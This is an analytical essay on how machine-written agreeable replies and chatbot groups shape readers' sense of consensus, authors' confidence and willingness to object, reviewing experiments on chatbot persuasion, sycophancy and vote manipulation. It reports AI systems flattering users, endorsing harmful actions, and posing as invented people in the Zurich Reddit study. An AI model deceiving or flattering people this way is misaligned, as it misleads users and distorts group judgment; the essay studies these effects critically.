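An earlier campaign gives some reason for doubt. Schroeder and colleagues note that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes limits of cost and speed that held back human-run operations, but cheaper writing doesn't by itself bring comments to more readers. Reach matters less in a small forum, where most members who care about a proposal will open the thread anyway.

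To test this directly, researchers would hide machine-written supporters in a thread, vary their number and ask readers how many members agree. The experiments below test parts of this. In most of them, people knowingly talked to several chatbots.

### Several chatbots against one

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether a view is more persuasive when several chatbots express it. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots, and told them beforehand that the chatbots were AI agents. The chatbots agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. Every group got the same arguments in the same order, whether one chatbot gave them all or several took turns.

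When three chatbots disagreed with participants, opinions moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale. When a single chatbot disagreed, opinions moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five chatbots did not shift opinions towards their view significantly more than one did. The advantage of three chatbots over one appeared when the topic was video games but not when it was self-driving cars.

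Agreeing chatbots are closer to the case of agreeable replies, but the results for them are less clear. Participants' opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agreeing chatbots, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Only the difference between five and three was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that five agreeing chatbots strengthen an opinion more than one does. A second measure, how far participants moved towards the chatbots' position, showed no significant differences. The two measures are identical for participants who started on the chatbots' side, unless they crossed to the other side, so a result that appears in only one measure is fragile.

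Participants also rated how much pressure they felt to agree and how much they relied on the chatbots' opinions as information. People who talked to five chatbots felt more pressure than people who talked to one (3.8 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale for self-driving cars, and 3.7 against 2.9 for video games). Reliance on the chatbots' opinions did not differ significantly. In written answers, six of 30 people who talked to five chatbots mentioned pressure to agree, compared with one of 31 who talked to a single chatbot. One of the six compared the chatbots to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". About a third of participants found the opposing arguments convincing, regardless of how many chatbots they talked to.

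Song and colleagues suggest that people see several chatbots as one system repeating itself, which would be reasonable since all five chatbots worked from one script. If this explanation is right, people who know that the voices are machines can discount them as evidence and still feel uncomfortable disagreeing with them.

However, the larger groups differed in more than size. Their chatbots endorsed one another's points, and two participants recalled being told in the chat that the chatbots all agreed. People in the five-chatbot group were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and within that group younger people reported more pressure. If pressure falls with age at the rate the researchers estimated, the age gap could account for about a third of the extra pressure on the topic of self-driving cars.

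### Unanimous, single and spreading opposition

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how many chatbots took each side. Each of their 127 British and American participants discussed two questions with three chatbots that ran on GPT-4o. One question was factual, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and the other was a matter of values or preference, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to 50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the chat and after each of four rounds. There were three versions:

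- all three chatbots opposed the participant throughout;
- one opposed the participant and two supported them throughout;
- one opposed at first, then the two supporters switched sides in the third and fourth rounds.

The table shows averages over the four rounds, calculated from Lee and Lee's statistical model. The first column of figures shows movement in either direction. The second shows net movement towards the opposing side, so a negative figure means people on average moved further towards their own side.

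| Question and chatbots | Size of opinion change | Net movement towards opposition | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, all three oppose | 31 | 12 | 16 |
| Factual, one opposes | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| Factual, opposition spreads | 18 | 3 | 20 |
| Value, all three oppose | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Value, one opposes | 11 | −2 | 8 |
| Value, opposition spreads | 11 | −5 | 9 |

People changed their opinions much more on factual questions than on questions of value, where the size of the change was the same whichever side the chatbots took. Agreement can suggest that an answer is correct, but only if the question has a correct answer. Some people may also have changed their factual answers because they were correcting mistakes, since the opposing chatbots were right whenever a participant had started out wrong. In the translation proposal, the cost of the work is a question of fact, but whether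 it deserves the money is partly a question of priorities. Supportive replies might therefore change a reader's beliefs about the cost more than they change her priorities.

Unanimous opposition produced the largest changes on factual questions, but these went in both directions, and the net movement towards three opponents was about the same as towards one. Unanimity therefore seems to have unsettled people more than it persuaded them. Ten of the 41 people who faced three opponents moved consistently towards them, compared with 14 of the 43 who faced one.

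Even the differences in the size of the change are uncertain. For the first two rounds, the second and third versions were identical, with one opponent and two supporters. Yet by the end of the second round, the average change on factual questions differed between these two groups by about seven points, which can only be chance. The gap between unanimous and single opposition at that stage was also about seven points. It grows to about 11 points if the two identical groups are combined, so unanimity probably had an effect, but its size is hard to estimate.

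*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a short workshop paper by the same two researchers about the same experiment, says that majority consensus "inflates confidence". The full results are weaker. Confidence rose in every version, and unanimous opposition did not raise it significantly more than the other versions did. The workshop paper cites a large effect, but that effect includes falls in confidence as well as rises. The only clear difference in how much confidence rose was on factual questions at the end of the chat, when people who had watched opposition spread were more confident than those who had faced one steady opponent.

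The workshop paper also reports that some people dismissed the chatbots on their side as "yes-men" and saw the lone dissenter as more independent. They changed their minds when the dissenter gave reasons they could check. This fits the figures for factual questions, where people moved towards a single opponent despite having two supporters.

Support may have had more effect on questions of value. Of the 86 people who began with two supporters, 36 moved consistently further towards their own side, compared with 7 of the 41 who had none. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is one of many possible comparisons in the data, so it needs a separate test. The experiment also never had all three chatbots agree with the participant, which would be the closest match to a thread of compliments.

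### A chatbot that lets itself be persuaded

An operator could also have one persona doubt a proposal at first and later accept it. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. One chatbot encouraged each participant to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second chatbot, Yuu, was also a target of the persuasion and began by raising doubts. Yuu agreed on the third of five turns in two of these conditions and never agreed in the other. Some participants first had a friendly chat with Yuu about their habits.

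| Condition | Attitude change compared with no second chatbot |
|---|---|
| Friendly chat, then Yuu is persuaded | +0.27 |
| No friendly chat, Yuu is persuaded | −0.16 |
| Friendly chat, Yuu is never persuaded | −0.36 |

These figures are differences on a five-point scale, calculated from the published comparisons. Only the last is statistically significant. Participants changed their attitudes more when a friendly Yuu was persuaded than when a friendly Yuu stayed doubtful. But the experiment doesn't show that a persuaded companion works better than none, and without the friendly chat the companion may even have made persuasion weaker. It shows more clearly that a companion who stays doubtful weakens persuasion. This resembles the survey by Donati and Song, in which opposing comments changed attitudes and supportive ones did not.

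Participants rated their own acceptance as rising sharply at the turn when Yuu gave in, which Sasaki and Inaba take as a sign of conformity. However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation, when they knew how it had ended. Part of the jump was also a recovery, because Yuu's doubts in the first turns had kept acceptance below that of people who talked to the persuading chatbot alone.

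### Hidden personas on r/changemyview

In an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted machine-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team used dozens of accounts and did not disclose that a machine had written the comments. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. A delta is a symbol that the original poster gives to a comment that changed or significantly challenged their view.

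The model invented experiences as well as arguments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that accounts posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes an account that made up a Hispanic wife and her family's immigration history. The prompts prepared for the study told the model not to lie about facts but allowed it to "make up a persona". Willison argues that this undermines any comparison between machines and people. Anyone free to invent a fitting life story, human or machine, may argue more persuasively than someone limited to their own.

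Critics objected mainly that the team had experimented on people without their consent. The team had also broken the community's rule against AI-generated comments, and the moderators accused it of impersonation. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but defended the study, saying that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to study persuasion without experimenting on members.

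The university formally warned the lead researcher. It told the moderators that it could not block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate given the value of the findings. The team had already shared an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), but the public copy was no longer available by 30 April 2025. The Decoder reported that the researchers had scrapped the study. The count of deltas therefore rests on preliminary findings.

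The study measured persuasion, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that machines can manufacture consensus. A delta records one author's reaction to a comment that disagreed with them, so it doesn't measure how many people other readers thought held the comment's view. The study does support an earlier step in the argument about swarms, since machine-written personas took part in a well-moderated forum for four months before the moderators learned of the experiment. But people reviewed every comment before it was posted, so the accounts were far from autonomous.

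### Known and hidden machines compared

The Zurich study and the chatbot discussions differed in too many ways to attribute the difference in their results to hiding the machines. On Reddit, posters had asked for counterarguments and were free to ignore them. In the laboratory, chatbots addressed participants directly in a live chat and sometimes jointly argued against them. The studies also measured different things, and none told only some of its participants that the voices were machines.

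If readers don't know that a machine wrote a comment, it should affect them exactly as a human comment with the same words and the same name would. The experiments with human-written comments are therefore a better guide than the discussions with chatbots to the effect of agreeing comments whose machine authorship is hidden. Those experiments could still be misleading, because machine-written comments may differ from human ones in content, for example by rarely objecting, and because readers who have heard a lot about AI comments may now trust any thread less than participants did a few years ago.

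The chatbot discussions are more useful for predicting what happens once readers know that machines wrote the comments. They suggest that the agreement would then lose much of its apparent value as evidence, but that readers might still feel uncomfortable being the odd one out. That discomfort would probably be weaker in a comment thread, because the replies address the author of the post and nobody is waiting for the reader to answer.

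These studies don't answer the central question about synthetic consensus. That would take an experiment that showed readers different numbers of the same supportive replies under a proposal, told some of them that a machine had written the replies, and asked everyone how many members supported the proposal. It would also need a group that saw no replies, because otherwise a difference between readers who were told and readers who weren't could come from either the replies or the warning.

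### When obvious unanimity backfires

Some participants became suspicious when every chatbot agreed. In Lee and Lee's experiment, one wrote, "It looked coordinated or scripted; why is no one raising a counterpoint?" Song and colleagues think that five opposing chatbots may have provoked reactance, a tendency to resist persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose. But they didn't measure reactance, and the evidence that five chatbots were less persuasive than three is thin. Three were significantly more persuasive than one, and five were not, but this doesn't establish a difference between three and five. In written answers, the share of participants who reported at least some change of opinion rose from 18% with one opposing chatbot to 29% with three and 37% with five. In *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), another experiment led by Song, five chatbots discussing paintings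 shifted opinions significantly more than one did.

Even without feeling any resentment, a reader can have good reason to be less convinced by twelve supportive replies than by three. The earlier calculation for eight replies, with its even starting odds and its probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, extends to any number. If $s$ is the probability she gives to one program having written every reply, her odds after $n$ supportive replies and no others are

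$$\frac{s + (1-s)\times 0.7^n}{s + (1-s)\times 0.4^n}$$

The table gives the resulting probability that most members back the plan. In the last column, she thinks people fake support more often for unpopular plans, so $s$ is 5% in the top line of the formula and 15% in the bottom line.

| Supportive replies | No suspicion | 10% suspicion | 5% if popular, 15% if unpopular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 61% | 59% |
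| 3 | 84% | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| 8 | 99% | 60% | 41% |
| 12 | over 99% | 53% | 30% |

With a constant 10% suspicion, three replies convince her most. With more than three, a program becomes the better explanation for the replies, and her estimate falls back towards 50%. It falls below 50% only in the last column, where heavy support becomes a sign that support for the plan had to be faked. There, the replies backfire and leave her thinking the plan is less popular than she did before reading them.

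The peak at three replies resembles Song and colleagues' result only by coincidence. Their participants knew that every voice was a machine, and this peak would move if the reader were more or less suspicious. Many real readers are probably closer to the first column, because people in experiments often fail to discount repeated opinions.

An operator can also avoid obvious unanimity. Song and colleagues advise designers of persuasive systems to have a few chatbots side with the user, so that people don't feel outnumbered. Lee and Lee recommend that agreeing chatbots give varied reasons. Both suggestions would work equally well for someone running fake personas. The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe would vary their tone and content from the start, so readers would have less reason to be suspicious.

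Genuine supporters can't easily do the same, so a suspicious reader will discount their honest replies too.

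## How agreeable replies change judgments of quality

Members reading the translation proposal have to judge how good it is as well as how many people support it. Twelve compliments may make a bystander think better of the proposal and make its author more confident in it, but someone who reads the whole thread may think worse of the discussion. The evidence for each effect comes from a different kind of experiment, and most of these experiments didn't involve compliments under a post.

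### What one early vote does to a comment

The best evidence about bystanders concerns votes. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at a news site where readers vote comments up or down. As soon as each comment appeared, the researchers randomly gave it an artificial up-vote, an artificial down-vote or neither, so the up-voted comments were no better than the others on average.

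According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote for it, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if five in a hundred viewers would normally vote for a comment, between six and seven would after a fake up-vote. Fake down-votes attracted more down-votes but also prompted other readers to vote the comment back up, and the two effects cancelled out.

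If replies work the same way as votes, undeserved praise is more likely to last than undeserved criticism. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested that this asymmetry might come from a generally positive mood on that site. Up-votes had an effect under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news. A proposal to spend a community's money on translation could plausibly belong to either group of topics.

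Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, found that fake up-votes attracted more voters and also changed the proportion of up-votes within groups of similar users. At least part of the effect was therefore a change of opinion. The paper reports little evidence that scores rose only because the fake votes drew in people who up-vote everything.

A similar experiment on Reddit had different results. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave random votes to posts and comments, then checked the scores four days later, leaving out their own votes.

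| | After a fake up-vote | After a fake down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 11.0% higher | 5.2% lower |
| Comments | no clear change in the average | 37.4% lower |

On Reddit, readers didn't correct the down-votes, possibly because Reddit ranks comments by score, while the first site listed them by time. An early down-vote on Reddit can push a comment down to where few people see it, so few can correct the vote. Reddit scores are also extremely uneven, and some of the paper's other tests found higher scores for up-voted comments, so the paper doesn't show that up-votes had no effect.

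### Popular songs in eight separate worlds

A small early advantage can also decide what becomes popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Some saw only the song and band names. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

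Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts. It was also less predictable, since the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A proposal is discussed only once, so its author can't know how it would have fared if the first reply had been an objection.

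It is less clear that the counts changed what people thought of the music. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data by splitting each download into two steps:

$$P(\text{download}) = P(\text{listen}) \times P(\text{download after listening})$$

They found that high counts made people more likely to listen to a song, but didn't make those who listened more likely to download it. This differs from Taylor's conclusion about votes. People who have just listened to a song can judge it by their own reaction, whereas someone voting on a comment about an unfamiliar subject may have little to judge by besides the score.

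### From an early vote to an early reply

An early supportive reply, like an early up-vote, shows later readers that somebody approved of the post before most of them had formed a view. It may also get the post seen by more people, since sites such as LinkedIn promote posts that attract comments. But the experiments above used votes and download counts, not supportive comments, so it is an inference that a reply would raise a post's standing as a vote does.

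A vote also gives readers nothing to doubt, since it only adds one to a number. A reply has a name and text, and readers can notice if the text is generic. But a reply can point out a real strength that readers had missed.

The experiments with actual comments only partly support the analogy. Readers of the climate posts liked a post better when the comments agreed with it than when they opposed it, but in Donati and Song's survey, attitudes were no more favorable with supportive comments than with no comments. An early compliment therefore seems more likely to get a proposal read than to make readers think much better of it.

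### What affirmation does to an author

A proposal's author knows it better than any bystander, but also has more reason to believe a compliment about it. The closest evidence comes from people who asked a chatbot about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

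On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The models also endorsed the user's action in 51% of 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only disputes in which the community blamed the person asking, so the human rate was zero by design. On statements describing harmful actions, the models' endorsement rate was 47%. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio.

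Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on 2,405 people. Some participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read one reply, while others discussed a real dispute of their own in a live chat with a chatbot. The responses either affirmed the participant's behaviour or disapproved of it. The table compares people who received affirmation with those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
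|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, so an author may value the replies least likely to improve the proposal.

The experiments had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they can't show how much of the gap came from affirmation making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. An author who received compliments instead of criticism would be in a similar position to these participants. If the author would otherwise have received no replies, the compliments could have a much smaller effect.

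Affirmation can change people's political and other attitudes, as well as how they judge their own conduct. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, summarise a study of 3,285 people by Rathje and colleagues (2025). Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards.

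### How confidence can rise without progress

Batista and Griffiths explain why greater certainty may not come with better judgment, even for someone who reasons perfectly from what she sees. Suppose a person is trying to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. She thinks two rules are equally likely, that the numbers must go up by two or that they must just be even. She tells a chatbot her guess, and it gives her an example that fits it.

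If she guessed "up by two", she might get 8-10-12. That example is much more likely under her rule than under "even numbers", because there are far more ways to pick three even numbers than three that go up by two. So she should become surer of her rule, if she assumes the chatbot picked the example without regard to her guess. If she had guessed "even numbers" instead, she might have got 2-8-14 and become sure of that rule.

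In general, let $p(h)$ be her belief in rule $h$, and suppose she names a rule $h^*$ with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then picks an example $d$ that fits $h^*$. Averaged over what she might have said, her belief after seeing the example is

$$\sum_d \frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}\;\sum_{h^*} p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*) = \sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h) = p(h)$$

The denominator equals the sum over $h^*$, so they cancel. On average, a crowd of such people would be no closer to the truth after asking than before, but each would tend to grow more confident in her first guess.

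Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Participants saw three sequences of three numbers, the first of which was always 2-4-6. After each one, they guessed the rule behind the sequences and stated their confidence in the guess. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

| How the chatbot chose the later sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
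|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth condition, the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking but gave it no instructions for choosing sequences, and 11.8% of people found the rule. That was no worse than in the default condition, so the compliments don't seem to have been the main problem. People did badly because they rarely saw a sequence that conflicted with their guess.

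An agreeable reply that restates a proposal's reasons similarly covers the cases the author already had in mind and leaves out the one that might cause trouble, such as a language that few members read. The comparison is limited because the puzzle was abstract and nothing depended on the answer. The sequences also provided evidence about the rule, whereas a restated reason provides none. An author who recognised the repetition should therefore gain no confidence from it.

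### From private chats to public replies

One result suggests these findings could apply outside private chats. In the second of their three experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, though AI had written all of them. The stated source did not significantly change the effect of affirmation on people's judgments of themselves. A machine-written compliment could therefore have a similar effect on a member who thinks another member wrote it.

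Other features of the experiments don't carry over so easily. Participants asked for a verdict on a personal dispute and got an answer written for it. Someone who posts a proposal gets short remarks from people who may just be polite, so she can give their praise less weight. Other members can also object in the same thread, which can't happen in a private chat. However, twelve compliments under twelve names may be more convincing than one adviser's opinion. The author of the translation proposal would plausibly become less willing to revise her budget, but testing this would require following authors who received different replies.

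### Four writing tools in small discussions

Reply assistants may also change how people rate the discussion they take part in. In Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of generative AI on social media*, 680 Americans held live discussions in groups of five on a site that resembled Reddit. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three subjects: whether cats are smarter than dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI help. Everyone in each of the other groups could use one of four tools, all running on GPT-4o:

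- a chat assistant beside the discussion;
- conversation starters, which suggested ways to begin a reply;
- feedback on a draft comment;
- ready-made replies, one agreeing with the comment above, one neutral and one disagreeing.

All four tools made comments longer, and conversation starters also spread participation more evenly. People who had the chat assistant or the ready-made replies said such help would make them more likely to join online discussions. But no tool made the discussion seem better to readers. Participants found comments less informative and lower in quality when their group had the chat assistant or conversation starters, and they used the "dislike" reaction more with every tool.

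| Tool | Members who used it | Rating of replies received, compared with no tool | Members whom others suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 94% | −0.18 | 38.9% |
| Conversation starters | 72% | −0.29 | 37.7% |
| Feedback on drafts | 75% | −0.09 | 39.1% |
| Ready-made replies | 64% | +0.07 | 43.6% |
| None | – | – | 13.8% |

The ratings are on a five-point scale and are adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics. In the main text, Møller and colleagues report significantly lower ratings with every tool except ready-made replies, but in the adjusted figures only the drop for conversation starters is clearly larger than chance would explain. The study also had only 136 groups, about 27 per condition, and one dull or quarrelsome group can lower five people's ratings at once.

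The ready-made replies come closest to a typical reply assistant. The tool always offered one reply of each kind, so people choosing at random would have picked agreement a third of the time. They chose agreement 48.6% of the time and disagreement 21.4%. They chose agreement slightly more often for oats and basic income than for cats, though that difference could be due to chance. So a tool that offers agreement and disagreement equally may still produce more agreement than disagreement, because of what its users choose.

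Groups with this tool also used the "love" reaction more, and were the only ones to rate the replies they received slightly higher than groups without AI did. This may mean people enjoy being agreed with, though "love" was the site's default reaction, so some of those clicks may have taken little thought.

AI help doesn't always make a discussion seem worse. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* describes an experiment in which an assistant suggested rewordings to people in divisive political conversations. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and made people more willing to let others express opposing views. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found that comments improved but activity fell, almost the reverse of what Møller and colleagues found. The assistant helped people who already had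 something to say, and the summaries gave people an overview of the debate. Conversation starters and ready-made replies help people comment when they have little to say, which may explain the different results.

### How praise can help a post and hurt its thread

Visible approval raised the standing of comments and songs, while AI-assisted comments lowered the standing of discussions. The two kinds of study measured different things, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. A fake vote affects the score of a single item and adds no text that could bore readers. Participants in the discussion experiment rated the comments and one another, but not the posts that started the threads, so the experiment can't show whether those posts gained or lost standing.

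Both effects could easily occur on one page. Suppose the translation proposal has four substantial replies that a reader would rate 4 out of 5, and then twelve compliments arrive that she would rate 2.5. Her average rating falls from 4 to about 2.9, and she may reasonably decide that the thread is a waste of time. But someone who sees only the number of replies in a list of posts, now sixteen instead of four, may think the proposal is important and open it.

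Differences in how closely people read may explain the apparent conflict. People who skim see the activity and the approving tone, but reading every reply reveals how little the replies contain. This is an inference from separate studies, and testing it would require asking the same readers to rate both a post and its thread.

### Fluent writing and suspected machines

Machine-written replies are usually fluent, but these studies show little sign that fluency makes a compliment more persuasive. None of them varied fluency alone. Comments written with the chat assistant averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 without AI, but readers thought they were worse. In interviews and questionnaires, people often complain that such text is generic, and several of Møller's participants called it robotic or impersonal. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between a warm, human-like style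 and a neutral, machine-like one in how much the reply changed people's judgments of themselves.

Votes on flagged Reddit comments suggest that readers don't mark a text down for machine authorship when they haven't noticed it. Once people suspect a machine, they think less of whoever posted the text. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* studied conversations in which people could send replies suggested by AI. The suggestions made conversations faster and their language more positive. But people who thought their partner was using the suggestions saw the partner as less cooperative, less friendly and more domineering. Some may have suspected their partner because they already disliked them.

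Suspicion can also fall on people who used no AI. In the discussions without any tool, participants suspected 13.8% of the other members of using AI, although the rules banned outside AI. The much higher figures in the other groups may not be due to the writing alone, since everyone there had a tool and could guess that the others did too. Adding a reply assistant to a forum may therefore make members doubt one another's comments, even those written without AI.

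A message can still influence readers who think less of its writer. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower when told it came from an AI system rather than a person, but it changed their judgments about as much. *People devalue generative AI’s competence but not its advice* reports a similar pattern for advice on problems such as climate change and saving money.

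Copenhagen Business School describes research suggesting that labelling content as AI-made could reduce engagement, especially where the content depends on authenticity or emotion. A compliment depends on both, so a member who sincerely likes the translation proposal but posts praise written by AI may lose some standing with the others if they know, while the praise still reassures the proposal's author.

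## Effects on who speaks and what a group concludes

Twelve compliments may not change the undecided member's opinion of the translation plan, but they may still discourage her from raising her concern about its cost, because people who think they are outnumbered may keep quiet. If she says nothing, the next reader will see one fewer objection.

### The spiral of silence as a loop

In 1974, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a process she called the spiral of silence. People notice which opinions seem popular, and those who feel outnumbered speak less because they fear isolation. Their silence makes their side look smaller than it is, so more people on that side go quiet.

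Whether the loop runs away depends on how strongly people react. Suppose a community is evenly split over a plan, and let $L$ be the lead of supportive comments over critical ones, so that 75% against 25% is a lead of 0.5. Suppose also that this lead makes supporters comment more often by a fraction $kL$, and opponents less often by the same fraction. The lead in the next round of comments is then

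$$L_{\text{next}} = kL$$

If $k$ is below 1, an accidental lead shrinks every round and disappears, but if $k$ is above 1, it grows until one side goes silent.

Machine-written replies keep the lead going because they arrive in every round. If a fraction $b$ of all comments are machine-written and supportive, the lead settles at

$$L = \frac{b}{1-k(1-b)}$$

The table shows the result when a quarter of the comments are machine-written.

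| Strength of reaction, $k$ | Lead of supportive comments | Fall in opponents' comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 points | none |
| 0.1 | 27 points | 3% |
| 0.34 | 34 points | 11% |
| 0.9 | 77 points | 69% |

Silence adds much to the false lead only when people react strongly. When they react weakly, nearly all of it comes from the machine-written replies.

A small drop in objections can matter when few people have one to make. Suppose only three members have noticed a mistake in the translation budget, and each would normally have an even chance of mentioning it. The chance that nobody does is 12.5%, and it rises to about 17% at $k = 0.34$.

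### How strongly people react

*The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) is a meta-analysis of 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. It found a small correlation, 0.10, between how much support people perceived for their opinion and how readily they expressed it. If half of all people feel they are in the majority and half of all people speak up, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55% of those who feel they are in the majority speak up, compared with 45% of the rest. As a rough guide, this puts $k$ near 0.1, far below the level at which the loop would run away.

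The effect was no weaker online than offline. It was largest, at 0.34 (about 67% against 33%), when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. A small forum whose members have known each other for years may be closer to this case than a comment section of strangers is.

These figures probably overstate the effect machine-written replies can have. Readers in the comment experiments gave comments only a tenth to a sixth of the weight when estimating support, so one side's lead in the thread produces a much smaller lead in those estimates. A correlation also doesn't show which way the cause runs, since people who talk a lot may come to assume that others agree with them.

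Most tests of the spiral of silence measure people only once, so they can show one step of the process but not whether it builds over time. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, used three waves of a survey about unemployment to test whether people's willingness to speak changed as their picture of public opinion changed. The results supported the idea of a process over time, but they don't show how fast it would happen in a comment thread.

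### Simulated bots and simulated raters

*Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of how few bots could start a spiral of silence. It used a simulation in which people in a network followed rules based on evidence about individual behaviour and influenced one another until a consensus emerged. The most central people determined that consensus 60–70% of the time. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2–4% of participants could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their positions in it and how densely it was connected.

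The bots' side won two times out of three, but if the two camps were evenly matched, it would have won about half the time without any bots. The simulated people also reacted strongly enough for one side to take over, whereas the meta-analysis suggests that real people, on average, react weakly. The simulation is better evidence about which features of a network would make bots dangerous than about how many bots it would take to tip opinion on a real site. *The strength of weak bots*, another simulation, suggests that bots can spread falsehoods even when they have little direct contact with people.

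In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 language-model agents, standing in for people, rate the same film one after another. When each agent had a persona and saw the average of the earlier ratings, early disagreement gave way to a dominant majority. When agents had personas but did not see earlier ratings, opinions stayed mixed. When they had neither, they defaulted to positive ratings. Because every agent had to give a rating, the simulation tests conformity among language models but provides little evidence about people who decide not to post.

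### Machines inside human groups

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with people to see what groups settle on when some members are machines. Each session had 24 players, who were all shown the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes. In each of 40 rounds, the players were paired at random, described the figure in one sentence, and then saw their partner's sentence and a similarity score. People earned more when the two sentences were more alike. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

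The experiment involved 127 people, 79 of whom took part in the comparison below. A consensus score of 1 would mean roughly that everyone ended up writing the same thing.

| Share of AI agents | People in the session | Final consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, but agents hindered agreement when they made up a third or a half of the group. At three quarters, agreement returned, but on a different kind of description. Players in the session with 12.5% agents settled on comparisons with real things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while players in the session with 75% settled on lists of shapes, using words such as "triangle" and "square". People in the 75% session were also less satisfied with the final description.

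Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the agents' influence. The agents' sentences resembled each other from the first round because all the agents ran on one model, and the agents changed their wording less than people did. A player who met several agents would keep encountering nearly the same sentence and could earn more by adopting it. Twelve drafts from one chatbot are similar in the same way, so they provide far fewer than twelve independent voices.

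When agents made up a third of the group, they used each lasting word about one and a half times as often per head as people did in the first few rounds after it appeared. The paper reports this as agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, which overstates their part because the measure already adjusts for group size, and a proportional contribution would score 50%.

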